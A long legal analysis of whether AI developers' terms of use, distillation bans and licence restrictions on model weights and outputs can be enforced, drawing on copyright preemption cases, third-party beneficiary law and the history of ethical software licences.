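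The Copyright Act itself preempts a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright deals with and the claimed right is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. The material need not be copyrighted. The Sixth Circuit described the shadow of the Act's preemption as "notably broader than the wing of its protection". Henderson and Lemley expect the output of AI models to fall within this broader area, though they know of no court that has decided the point. They also mention an Eleventh Circuit decision that put ideas outside the rule, and hope that other judges will ignore it.

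Most disputes are about whether the contract claim is equivalent to a copyright claim, and courts look for an "extra element" that makes it different in kind. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which concerned copied telephone listings, Judge Frank Easterbrook found that element in the agreement itself because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. On this reasoning, copyright law almost never displaces a contract, even one that few people read.

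The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached the opposite conclusion in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms of service by showing the transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the people who did. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was using a contract to get control over copying, which only a copyright owner can have.

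Which approach applies depends on where the case is heard. In 2017 the law professor Guy Rub counted five federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, that took the ProCD view. Henderson and Lemley place the Second, the Sixth and "perhaps" the Ninth Circuits on the other side. The Ninth Circuit's position matters a great deal because so many AI companies are in California. Rub still reads that court as favouring contract enforcement, and his guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, refers to many of its decisions that rejected this defence.

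His post welcomed a third approach, conflict preemption, under which a judge asks whether enforcing the contract would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup applied it against X in its suit over Bright Data's scraping. X's terms forbade scraping. Meeker (2024) reports in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* that such clauses had become more common as AI developers scraped sites for training data. But X's users owned their posts and had given X only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup held that X was trying to exclude others from material it did not own. He also held that enforcing the terms would deprive others of fair use, the right to copy for certain purposes without permission, and restrict access to facts that belong to everyone.

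Judge Alsup distinguished X's "massive regime of adhesive terms" from a contract that two sophisticated parties had negotiated. His objection, which he acted on in his ruling, is close to Radin's complaint that firms use mass-market forms to replace public law. He also left room for state laws that serve other interests, such as privacy.

Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) called the decision a significant departure from earlier cases and suggested it might have gone differently if X had owned the posts. Alsup (2024) soon showed the decision's limits in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, when he let X pursue claims in November 2024 that Bright Data had used fake accounts and overloaded X's servers. He again refused to let X sue over the copying and sale of data, as MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024) reports. One trial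 judge's decision does not bind other trial judges, even in the same court.

Judge Thompson, of the same court, reached a different result in Reddit's case. She held that none of Reddit's five claims, including breach of contract, was equivalent to a copyright claim. According to an April 2026 client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, she relied on the restrictions in Reddit's user agreement, its technical barriers and, for one of the claims, its users' privacy. The ruling helps anyone who wants to enforce online terms, but it may not settle the preemption question. Reddit (2026) had argued that "complete" preemption, which moves a case into federal court, differs from ordinary preemption, which is a defence to the claim. Judge Thompson sent the case back to a California state court, where Anthropic may still be able to raise that defence.

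Anthropic's position in this case is awkward because it restricts the use of its own models through standard terms, yet it argued that copyright law preempts Reddit's terms. Henderson and Lemley had foreseen that a company scraping the web for training data would gain more from a broad preemption rule than it would lose, and would therefore have a reason never to ask a court to enforce its own terms.

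### Competing models, commercial use and harmful use

The result also depends on what the term forbids. The table simplifies Henderson and Lemley's forecasts for three common kinds of restriction.

| Restriction | Courts that follow *ProCD* | Courts that follow *Genius* | Judges who apply conflict preemption as in *X Corp.* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models on the output | May well survive | Probably fails | Probably fails |
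| No commercial use | Almost certainly survives | At risk if the use consists of copying | At risk |
| No harmful use | Probably survives | Has an argument, because the ban concerns purpose | Should often survive, unless it disguises a commercial aim |

Distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, can produce a cheaper model with similar abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all forbidden it in some form. A suit to enforce such a ban would closely resemble *Genius*, because a company would be using its terms to stop others from copying text it does not own. Alsup's reasoning fits even better, because developers who want to ban distillation commonly defend their own training on other people's work as fair use.

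Bans on competing models also face legal obstacles other than preemption. Making access to a product depend on a promise not to compete can draw scrutiny under competition law, and California voids most agreements of that kind. If the developer sued for copyright infringement instead, the defendant could raise copyright misuse as a defence. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds*, an appeals court upheld that defence because a software licence barred customers from developing competing products for ninety-nine years.

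A non-commercial limit, such as the one in the FLUX licence, looks more like a request for payment. Even courts with a strict view of preemption usually enforce promises to pay, and the term that Easterbrook upheld in *ProCD* was a ban on commercial use. But Alsup counted X's wish to charge for its data against the company. Henderson and Lemley observe that a developer who wants money could set a price, whereas a non-commercial limit shuts out competitors whatever they would pay.

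Harm-based bans are more likely to survive copyright preemption because they depend on what the user does to other people. A ban on impersonation protects privacy and reputation, and a ban on writing malicious code protects computer users. Neither gives the developer anything like a copyright owner's control over copying. Under conflict preemption, such bans resemble the privacy laws that Alsup was willing to leave in force. Enforcing a ban on faking nude pictures of a colleague, for example, seems unlikely to frustrate any purpose of the Copyright Act.

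Because these bans have so little to do with copying, breaching them probably does not infringe copyright under *MDY v. Blizzard*. For the same reason, there is little reason for copyright law to displace the contract claim.

Not every item in an acceptable use policy would benefit. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once warned in its terms that it would come and find any user who knowingly infringed someone else's intellectual property and cost the company money. That term is about copying, and Henderson and Lemley compare it to the claims that failed in *Genius* and *X Corp.* They also expect courts to be harder on vague restrictions.

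### A disinformation campaign on a hosted model

Henderson and Lemley test the argument on a hypothetical case. A group in the United States hides its location with virtual private networks and uses a version of ChatGPT that requires no login. It copies social media posts into the model and uses the output to reply to real people. OpenAI cannot easily detect or block the campaign, the press blames the company, and OpenAI sues the leaders for breaching its ban on disinformation.

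The leaders would argue that OpenAI is complaining about the copying and display of text, which copyright law governs, and that OpenAI does not own the text. OpenAI would answer that it objects to the purpose of the posts and the damage they do to the company. Henderson and Lemley find support for OpenAI in a case against Abercrombie & Fitch, which had printed a photograph of surfers in its clothing catalogue, named them, and sold shirts like the ones they wore in the picture. The Ninth Circuit let the surfers sue over the use of their identities, and later explained that the retailer had gone well beyond republishing a photograph. By analogy, a ban on deceiving voters goes beyond a ban on republishing text.

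Conflict preemption remains a risk, since OpenAI would still be imposing private rules on text that nobody owns. Henderson and Lemley think policy should, and probably would, decide the matter in OpenAI's favour, because there are strong reasons to enforce a ban on deceiving the public and few to protect people who break it.

Their example is meant to test preemption, but OpenAI would also face other difficulties. The group had no account, so it could deny having agreed to the terms. OpenAI would also have to identify people who had tried to hide, and quantify the damage to its reputation.

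Even so, the example shows an advantage of private bans, which could restrict speech that American public law cannot. The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents Congress from outlawing much false or hateful speech, but it does not restrict a private company's contracts. The same freedom would let a few large companies decide what people may use AI to say, and Henderson and Lemley are uneasy about that. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect faked intimate images, however, so legislatures can ban those directly.

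### The European answer in Ryanair

European law is more permissive about contracts that restrict the use of material nobody owns. Ryanair required visitors to its website to tick a box accepting terms that forbade commercial scraping. PR Aviation, a Dutch company that ran a flight-comparison site, took flight data from the site anyway. It relied on the EU's Database Directive of 1996, which gives lawful users of a protected database some rights that no contract can remove. The case reached the EU Court of Justice on the assumption that neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected Ryanair's data. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the court held that the directive did not apply to such a database, and that its owner could restrict use by contract, subject to national law.

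In the EU, a company with no property right may impose stricter terms than a company that has one, because legislation gives users of some protected works certain rights that contracts may not override. The United States lacks clear provisions of this kind, a gap that Hansen, Xu and Samberg criticise in *Contractual Override* on behalf of libraries and researchers, so American judges have to work with preemption.

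Several scholars doubt that EU copyright covers model weights. If they are right, a European court following *Ryanair* would have no reason under the Database Directive to refuse a developer's claim against a user who had clicked "Agree". The user would have to look for a defence in consumer law, competition law or general national contract law. On this point, use restrictions on AI models may be considerably easier to enforce in Europe than in much of the United States.

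### Hacking, circumvention and trade secrets

Developers have also looked beyond contract law. The most threatening option used to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, because some courts thought that breaking a website's terms exceeded authorised access. The Supreme Court largely rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The court held that because he was entitled to use the database for his work, he did not violate the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

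A user who opens a hosted model with his own account and asks it for something forbidden is in much the same position. Some scholars argue that "jailbreaking", or wording a request so that a model's safeguards fail, could still count as unauthorised access. Henderson and Lemley think this stretches the idea of hacking too far, since the user has only asked a question that the model answered. The argument is weaker still against someone who removes a filter from downloaded weights, because the developer has already given him access to the whole model.

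A Ninth Circuit ruling of August 2026 supports the same conclusion. Perplexity, an AI company, offered a browser assistant that shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts at their request. Amazon objected that the assistant did not identify itself and broke its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop in March, reasoning that Amazon's permission mattered and its customers' did not. The appeals court lifted those restrictions, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. But ZwillGen notes that the judges said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, which leaves Amazon relying on its contract, as an AI developer does.

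The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent digital locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office took the view in 2024 that neither bypassing a model's safeguards nor retraining the model to avoid them amounts to circumvention. A New York judge ruled in December 2025 that a crawler does not violate the act by ignoring a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that a website asks crawlers not to visit (summarised in Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*). If an instruction to crawlers is not a digital lock, a term in an acceptable use policy is surely not one either.

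Trade secret law cannot protect weights that a company has published. It may protect the weights of a hosted model, but it allows people to work out a secret by studying the product, and a standard-form ban on doing so might be preempted.

A claim for trespass to the developer's computers requires actual harm to them. X managed to allege such harm against Bright Data by stating that scrapers forced it to buy 10–20% more server capacity, at a cost of over $100 million a year. A man who requests a single nude picture causes no such harm, and if he runs the model at home, he does not use the company's computers at all.

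### What a court could award

Even if a developer such as Black Forest Labs overcomes all these obstacles and proves a breach, it may have no useful claim for money. Contract damages compensate the party to whom the promise was made for its own loss. Here the man has injured his colleague, and the company may have lost nothing. A reader's comment under SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* argues that damages for breach of an acceptable use policy are likely to be $0 because the harm usually falls on a third party. Henderson and Lemley do say that damages would be hard to ascertain, but the commenter is right that they give this too little attention.

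In California the lack of loss can defeat the claim. Alsup dismissed part of X's case partly for this reason, quoting the state's rule that a "breach of contract without damage is not actionable" (MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*). Delaware, whose law governs the FLUX licence, allows nominal damages, often a single dollar. A developer could try setting damages in the contract, but American courts refuse to enforce such a clause if the sum is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of loss.

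Lacking copyright matters most when a developer seeks damages. An owner who registered its copyright in time can claim up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, without proving any loss. That might deter people, but a developer can claim it only if copyright protects the weights and the use restriction is a condition of the licence.

Black Forest Labs could also ask for an injunction, a court order forbidding the man to use the model in this way again. It would have to persuade a judge that money is an inadequate remedy, which should be easy if the damages are only a dollar. It may be harder to show that the company itself, and not just his colleague, will suffer without the order. If the man disobeyed the injunction, he would risk a fine or jail, so the private ban would have some of the force of a public one. But the order would restrain only him and anyone acting with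 him, and the company would have to go back to court to restrain another user.

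## Legal analysis: downstream users and victims who never signed

The man in the last example clicked "Agree", but someone who gets an open-weight model second-hand may never see its licence. Suppose developer A publishes an image model under a licence that forbids faked intimate images and contains a flow-down clause. B downloads the weights from A's page, accepts the licence, and re-uploads the files elsewhere without the licence. C finds B's copy and uses it to make a nude picture of his colleague, D.

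Only A and B have a contract with each other. The table lists the claims that each person might bring under American law.

| Claim | Possible ground | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Breach of the duty to pass on the licence, or infringement if A owns copyright in the weights | A must identify B and show a loss. Copyright law may displace the contract claim. |
| A against C | Infringement, if A owns copyright in the weights | C agreed to nothing, so A has no contract claim. |
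| B against C | None | B imposed no terms. |
| D against C | Invasion of privacy, or a statute on intimate images | The ban gives D nothing to enforce, because C never promised to obey it. |
| D against B | Breach of B's promise to A, if D is a beneficiary of it | A court may find that A and B did not mean D to have this right. |
| D against A | Perhaps negligence | A has a right to enforce the ban but promised nobody that it would. |

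A's best target is B, who did agree to the licence, but copyright matters even more to a claim that B failed to pass on the licence than to one about harmful use. If copyright protects the weights, the duty to pass on the licence resembles the duty to give credit in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, because B breaches it by distributing copies. If copyright does not protect them, the claim's connection with copying counts against A. Henderson and Lemley point out that courts open to preemption arguments usually target licence terms that restrict how people copy a model or name its derivatives. B may therefore find it easier to challenge the clause requiring it to pass the ban on to C than C would find it to challenge the ban itself.

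Copyright would also give A a claim against C, even if C honestly believed that B's copy was free to use, because innocent copying still infringes. Without copyright, A has to argue that the ban binds C because C received the files.

### Why contracts do not normally follow goods

American courts have resisted that argument for over a century. The publisher Bobbs-Merrill printed a notice in its novel *The Castaway* that no dealer was licensed to sell the book for less than a dollar and that doing so would infringe the copyright. Macy's, the New York department store, sold it for 89 cents. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), the Supreme Court held that copyright did not let the publisher control the price of later sales by notice. Macy's had made no agreement with the publisher about the price, so there was no contract to enforce either.

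The Supreme Court took the same view of patents in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold toner cartridges at roughly 20% off to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Other companies bought, refilled and resold the empties, and Lexmark sued them for patent infringement. The Court held that Lexmark had exhausted its patent rights in each cartridge by selling it. Lexmark might have a contract claim against a customer who broke the agreement, but it could not use its patents against the refillers. Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a garage that repairs and resells used cars, which could hardly operate if the maker of every part kept patent rights after the first sale.

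In *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000), Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith argue that the law allows only a short list of standard property rights because the people who invent unusual ones do not bear the burden this puts on everyone else in the market. Suppose the law let the owner of a watch sell someone a property right to use it on Mondays only. Every other buyer of a second-hand watch would then have to check whether Mondays were included. People may put almost anything they like in a contract, by contrast, because it binds only themselves.

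A servitude is a restriction that passes with property to later owners. Servitudes on land are common, partly because buyers can look them up in a public register, but most goods have no such register. In *The New Servitudes* (2008), Molly Van Houweling compared software licences with these older restrictions. She asked whether the traditional objections still held, including the difficulty of discovering a restriction, the power it gives people to control property long after parting with it, and its effects on outsiders. In 2016, Christina Mulligan took up the problem for household devices, where a person may own the machine but have only a licence for the software that makes it work.

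These objections apply to some restrictions on model weights more than others. Someone who merges five models, each with its own list of forbidden uses, has to read and reconcile five lists. But a ban on faking intimate images places almost no burden on honest users, and if every licence contained it in the same words, nobody would need to look for it. Merrill and Smith's reasoning therefore supports a few standard licences, such as the RAIL family, over a different one for each developer.

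Software companies can avoid exhaustion by licensing copies instead of selling them. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a man who sold second-hand copies of a design program on eBay could not rely on the first-sale rule, because Autodesk had only licensed the copies to its customer. Exhaustion would not have helped B anyway, since it lets the owner of a copy resell that copy, and B made new ones. But Autodesk could assert its rights against someone with whom it had no contract only because it owned the copyright, and A may own nothing comparable.

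### Why outputs are harder to bind than weights

Henderson and Lemley observe that the courts that have approved "covenants running with the software" were generally considering a term that was attached to a specific thing, travelled with it and was shown to each new user. A program can meet these conditions by displaying its licence whenever someone installs it. Model weights are less suitable because they are only numbers and display nothing by themselves. Still, they form a recognisable file, and an honest distributor can put the licence in the same folder.

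A model's output is usually text or an image with no terms attached. Developers generally let users share it, so a user who passes it on does not breach the terms. OpenAI's terms contained a "no assignment of rights" clause that could be read as a ban on passing output to others, but Henderson and Lemley think that reading is inconsistent with how the company behaves. Even under that reading, the clause would bind only the user.

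Model output spreads without anyone keeping track of where it came from. Researchers publish large collections of it, and people paid to write or label training data sometimes submit a chatbot's answers as their own. A company that trains a competing model on such a dataset has not agreed to the developer's terms. A user would also not necessarily break those terms by asking a model a series of questions on behalf of someone who wanted to work out how it functions. If the user did break them, the developer could sue the user, but this would be "cold comfort" if the user were an individual with little money and the competitor could carry on.

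To prevent this escape, Open RAIL-M, the standard RAIL licence for open models, defines derivatives to include any new model trained on the original's output to perform similarly. The definition binds anyone who accepted the licence, but a stranger who found the output online can ignore it.

D has the same problem with the picture itself. Suppose C sends it to a friend who posts it. The friend has never used the model or accepted any terms, but the posting may cause most of the harm. A statute against publishing such images can apply to the friend as well as to C.

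### What Open RAIL-M requires of a distributor

A flow-down clause is meant to make up for the missing property right with a series of contracts. A binds B, B has to bind C, and C has to bind anyone who receives the model from C. Kyle Mitchell examined two sentences meant to do this in Open RAIL-M. The licence came from Responsible AI Licenses and BigScience, the research collaboration behind the BLOOM language model.

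Under one of these sentences, the restrictions "MUST be included as an enforceable provision by You" in any agreement governing the use or distribution of the model. Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, notes that this obliges a distributor to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them. He also cannot tell who is meant to be able to enforce them. If "by You" modifies "enforceable", the distributor can enforce them, and perhaps nobody else can. If it modifies "included", the sentence does not specify who can, and the default rules apply, under which the parties to a contract may sue for breach and the owner of the intellectual property may sue for infringement.

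The other sentence obliges the distributor to "require" all of its users "to comply with" the paragraph on restricted uses. Mitchell would add "agree to", because lawyers associate agreement with contract but do not reliably associate compliance with it. It is also unclear how much a distributor has to do. To "require" compliance might mean complaining to a user who breaks the rules, threatening to sue, or suing, and Mitchell says he could argue it both ways.

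He tests the wording on a case much like the chain above, in which BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass Mitchell online. He does not know whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

Mitchell proposes changes that go well beyond the wording. A stronger licence could explicitly require distributors to bind their users, enforce the terms against them, and report suspected violations back up the chain. It could also let the original developers enforce the terms indirectly, and let people harmed by a forbidden use enforce the ban themselves. Mitchell thinks such a licence would deter more people even if nobody sent a threatening letter, though only those who read licences and have something to lose.

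A company with a legal department could manage these duties, but a student who shares a modified model cannot be expected to sue strangers, and might choose a model with a simpler licence. Kate Downing's complaint that some RAIL bans are too vague would also be stronger. A developer can decide not to pursue a borderline case, but if any injured stranger could sue, users would have to guess how thousands of potential claimants might read the licence.

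B breaks the chain by leaving out the licence, and better drafting would not prevent this. Under the GNU General Public License, by contrast, each recipient gets a licence directly from all the program's authors, according to the complaint quoted in *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (Mitchell, 2021). The FLUX licence uses much the same method. But C still has to accept the authors' offer, and he cannot accept terms he has never seen. Unless copyright protects the weights, he also has little reason to look for the licence.

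### Whether the person in the picture can enforce the ban

Suppose B had kept the licence with the files and C had accepted it. C would then have promised not to fake intimate images, and D would want to enforce that promise. American law lets an outsider enforce a contract if she is an intended beneficiary, but not if she would merely happen to gain from it. The California Supreme Court set out the state's test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must in fact benefit from the contract, benefiting her must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and letting her sue must fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations.

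D clearly benefits from the ban. To show that this was its purpose, she can argue that a ban on non-consensual intimate images makes little sense except as protection for the people in them. But a developer fighting preemption may argue, like OpenAI in Henderson and Lemley's disinformation example, that the ban protects the company itself. The more the developer relies on that argument, the harder it is for D to show that the ban was meant to benefit her.

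*Doe v. Wal-Mart*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2009, concerned a similar arrangement. Wal-Mart's supply contracts included a code of conduct that required foreign suppliers to obey local law on pay, working hours and child labour, and provided for inspections of their factories. Workers in China, Bangladesh and other countries sued Wal-Mart as beneficiaries of the contracts, claiming that their employers regularly broke the code and that Wal-Mart knew its monitoring was inadequate. The court held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not promised the suppliers that it would, so the workers had no promise to enforce. Their other claims, including negligence, also failed.

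The workers were in D's position and Wal-Mart was in the developer's. Black Forest Labs says it may make random checks, but that is not a promise to D, just as Wal-Mart's right to inspect was not a promise to the workers. However, the workers were suing Wal-Mart, which had received the promises, not the suppliers that had made them. The decision is therefore a serious obstacle to a claim by D against A, but a much smaller one to a claim against C, who broke his own promise.

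A pending case against the television maker Vizio may show how willing courts are to let outsiders enforce a public licence. Vizio's televisions run on Linux, which comes under version 2 of the GNU General Public License. A company that distributes software under this licence must supply the source code. Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that bought a Vizio television, sued in California in 2021, alleging that Vizio had refused to hand over the complete code. It argues that buyers hold rights under the contract between Vizio and the developers of Linux (Software Freedom Conservancy, 2026). According to DLA Piper (2026), copyright holders had brought all earlier American cases on this licence.

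Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that the licence was only a copyright permission and not a contract. A federal judge disagreed and sent the case back in May 2022, as *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022) reports. The distinction matters to D as well, because an outsider can be the beneficiary of a promise but not of a bare permission. In December 2023 the state court held that copyright law did not preempt the contract claim and refused to end the case before trial, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). The ruling did not establish that the Conservancy was a beneficiary, because to win at that stage Vizio had to show that no reasonable person could regard it as one, as Sonar's *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL* explains.

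The judge then appeared to favour the Conservancy on a narrower ground, a direct promise to the buyer. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reports her provisional view that this promise gave Vizio a duty to supply the code. But in February 2026 she left both the direct-promise and beneficiary theories for a jury. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) describes the alleged promise as an offer of source code in the television's menu, which a Conservancy employee accepted through customer support. The parties disagree about when this happened and who made the request. The judge found the beneficiary question unsettled, partly because it depended on disputed evidence about what the licence was intended to do.

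The court scheduled the trial for 10 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* (2026), but the Conservancy's case page, last updated in February, gives only "late 2026". It is unclear whether the trial has taken place.

Even a clear victory for the Conservancy would help D only indirectly. A television buyer receives the licensed software, and the licence mentions offering source code to "any third party", whereas D never receives the model and a typical ban mentions no right of hers. Her case is stronger on harm, because she has suffered an obvious injury, while Baker Botts expect the Conservancy to have trouble proving harm because it wants code, not money. If D could sue C on his promise, a court would measure her loss instead of the developer's, which removes the main reason a developer's own claim may be worth only a dollar.

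D might still recover less than she deserves. American courts rarely award contract damages for distress unless breaching that kind of contract was particularly likely to cause it. A promise not to fake nude pictures of people seems to fit that exception well, but D would have to persuade a court to extend the exception to someone who was not a party to the contract.

### Gates, inducement and named beneficiaries

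A developer can reduce the number of people in C's position by gating the download, requiring people to identify themselves and accept the licence before they get the weights. The developer then knows who B is and can prove that B agreed. But the gate covers only downloads from the developer's own page. In February 2023, Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly, so others could download them without going through Meta's gate.

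A developer might instead sue a later user for inducing a breach of contract. This claim is a tort, which requires no agreement between the parties, so it can reach someone who never accepted the licence. In California, the developer must show that the user knew of the contract, acted to bring about a breach, and caused a loss. A company that paid B to strip the licence and hand over the weights could well be liable, but C, who merely found the files, would not be. Similarly, Henderson and Lemley think a developer might have a claim against a user who worked with an outsider to break the terms, but they doubt many real cases would qualify.

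A licence could give D more protection by stating that any identifiable person shown in a forbidden image may enforce the ban against the user who made it. Nothing in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* would prevent this, and the developer could give D rights against users without accepting any duty to her itself. English law would probably enforce such a clause, because the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a contract that expressly says she may, provided it identifies her by name, class or description. German law also allows contracts that give outsiders enforceable rights.

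The FLUX licence does the opposite by excluding third-party rights, which would probably defeat D's contract claim even against a user who had clicked "Agree". Such a clause is understandable, because it helps the company avoid lawsuits it cannot control, and customers do not want to face claims from strangers. Mitchell finds Open RAIL-M unclear on whether victims can sue, so D could at least argue for a right to sue under that licence.

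In the original chain, however, naming D as a beneficiary would not give her a contract claim against C, because he never accepted the licence. Naming her could help her against B if the clause also let victims enforce B's duty to pass on the licence. D would then have to prove that B's omission caused her injury, and C could well have made the picture even if B had left the licence in the folder.

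## Historical comparison: licences that banned uses before foundation models

Programmers were putting use restrictions in public licences decades before downloadable image generators existed. Copyright clearly protects source code, which gave them an advantage that developers of open-weight models may lack. Their experience therefore gives some idea of what a ban can achieve when the work is clearly protected.

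### Why open-source licences may not forbid uses

The University of California, Berkeley once distributed a program for designing electronics under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. Perens (1999), in *Analysis of the Open Source Definition*, praised the sentiment but objected that people who had acquired the program under that licence still had to put the ban in every version they derived from it, even though apartheid had ended. By contrast, when the US Congress repealed its own sanctions on South Africa in 1993, the repeal applied to everyone at once.

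Bruce Perens was the main author of the Open Source Definition, which sets the criteria for open-source licences. Under clause 6, a licence may not stop anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the clause is mainly meant to stop licensors from excluding commercial users. Perens interpreted it more broadly, saying that an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion organisation must both be able to use the software. He thought their dispute belonged in Congress, not in a licence.

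The free software movement, which Richard Stallman founded in the 1980s, has the same rule and calls it "freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Stallman gives several practical reasons for it in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. A ban on fraud is superfluous where fraud is already a crime. A ban on torture won't restrain a government that tortures people, because the developer would have to enforce the licence through that government's courts. People disagree about many other activities, such as experiments on animals. An operating system has hundreds of components, and if each author banned the uses they disliked, a lawful user would have to check all their licences before starting a task. Stallman expects most users would give up and buy proprietary software.

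Stallman also objects on principle that the developer of a text editor, like the maker of a pen, has no business controlling what people write with it.

Stallman's examples of fraud and torture leave out harmful private conduct that most people condemn but the law does not yet forbid, as was the case with faked intimate images in many countries until recently. A licence ban on such conduct would not duplicate existing law, and the offender would usually be a private person whom a court could restrain. His case against such a ban therefore rests on his other arguments, about the burden on lawful users and the power it gives developers.

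### "Good, not Evil"

The best-known ban of this kind, which may have been a joke, came from Douglas Crockford, an American programmer who popularised JSON, a format for exchanging data between computers. In 2002 he added one sentence to the MIT licence, which allows almost any use: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Anyone may use the JSON format itself, but Crockford applied the licence to several popular tools, including JSLint, which checks JavaScript code for errors, and a library for reading JSON in Java. In *JSON License Limitations*, the software-scanning company Black Duck counted components under the licence in over 2,300 of the projects it tracked.

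Meeker (2019), in *Good and not Evil*, quotes the Free Software Foundation's opinion that the JSON licence's sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" restricts use and so conflicts with freedom 0. Some programmers replied that no court would enforce it. Fontana explains in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016* that the foundation would not take this for granted. Vice's *Open Source Devs Reverse Decision to Block ICE Contractors From Using Software* reports that Google stopped hosting software under the licence in 2009. IBM's lawyers asked Crockford for an exception, and he satisfied them by giving IBM and "its customers, partners, and minions" permission to use JSLint for evil.

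Mitchell cites IBM's requests as evidence that companies worth suing take even a very vague rule seriously. Contractor and colleagues draw a different lesson, that most users can persuade themselves they are not doing evil. Both seem right, since the rule worried careful companies with no evil plans but would hardly have troubled anyone planning evil.

The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, accepted the licence for years. In October 2016 a member complained that the licence was making others reluctant to adopt Apache software, and the foundation soon banned it. Jagielski (2016), in *JSON License and Apache Projects*, told developers of the decision and admitted that users had raised no real outcry. In its *ASF 3rd Party License Policy*, the foundation now objects to subjective bans in licences that do not name anyone to interpret them. Debian, a volunteer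 project that distributes a free operating system, programmed its package checker to report the sentence as an error (*license-problem-json-evil*).

Crockford dropped the restriction in 2022 and put the Java library in the public domain. Some users on GitHub then asked him for a formal licence, because their lawyers were unsure what "public domain" meant. Old copies kept the old terms, and Roque (2023), in *JSON license*, found 67 plugins for Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, that still depended directly on restricted versions.

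### Licences with a cause

In 2018 the developer Jamie Kyle changed the licence of Lerna, a tool for managing JavaScript projects, to bar 16 organisations because of their work with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Unlike Crockford, he named his targets, which included Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. The other lead developers had agreed to the change, but one of them, Daniel Stockman, reversed it within a day and removed Kyle from the project, citing earlier breaches of its code of conduct. Stockman wanted ICE abolished, but he called the clause unenforceable and its effect "almost 100% negative", according to Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up*.

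Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License, published the next year, was a more lasting attempt. As quoted in Boing Boing's *The Hippocratic License* (2019), it barred uses that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" people's well-being in violation of the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration gave the ban a published standard, which the ban on "Evil" had lacked.

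In early 2020 the licence was adopted by vcr, a testing tool for the Ruby programming language on which more than 15,000 other code repositories depended. Sonar's *Evaluating an ethical license for corporate use*, written by a lawyer, predicted that most users would never notice the change. More careful companies would find that the licence was not on their approved list and stay with the last version of vcr under the MIT licence. The few that read the text would find that an early version forbade harm to other people's "economic well-being", which any successful competitor causes. Version 2.0 removed that problem but let the licensor end a company's rights on an allegation alone. The lawyer sympathised with the licence's aims but still told Sonar's own developers to keep the MIT version.

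Debian did much the same. In a March 2021 email exchange, *Re: ruby-vcr* (2021), its developers considered removing vcr altogether. One of them then went back to version 5.0.0, added a few patches and found that the six packages he tested still worked. Sonar and Debian could both avoid the new licence without breaking it, because the old permission still applied to the old code. A developer usually cannot withdraw a free licence already granted, whereas a statute can change what people may do with things they already own.

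In *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*, Perens objected that the licence tried to supplement all of criminal and civil law with a single sentence in a copyright licence. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's *Ethical open source licensing* mailing list doubted that anyone could win a copyright claim that required proof of a human rights violation when nobody had prosecuted the violation itself. This seems too pessimistic, since civil courts often decide whether someone did something for which they were never prosecuted. The contributor made a better point about the remedy, predicting that an offender would stop using the software, which might satisfy the developer but would do little for the victims.

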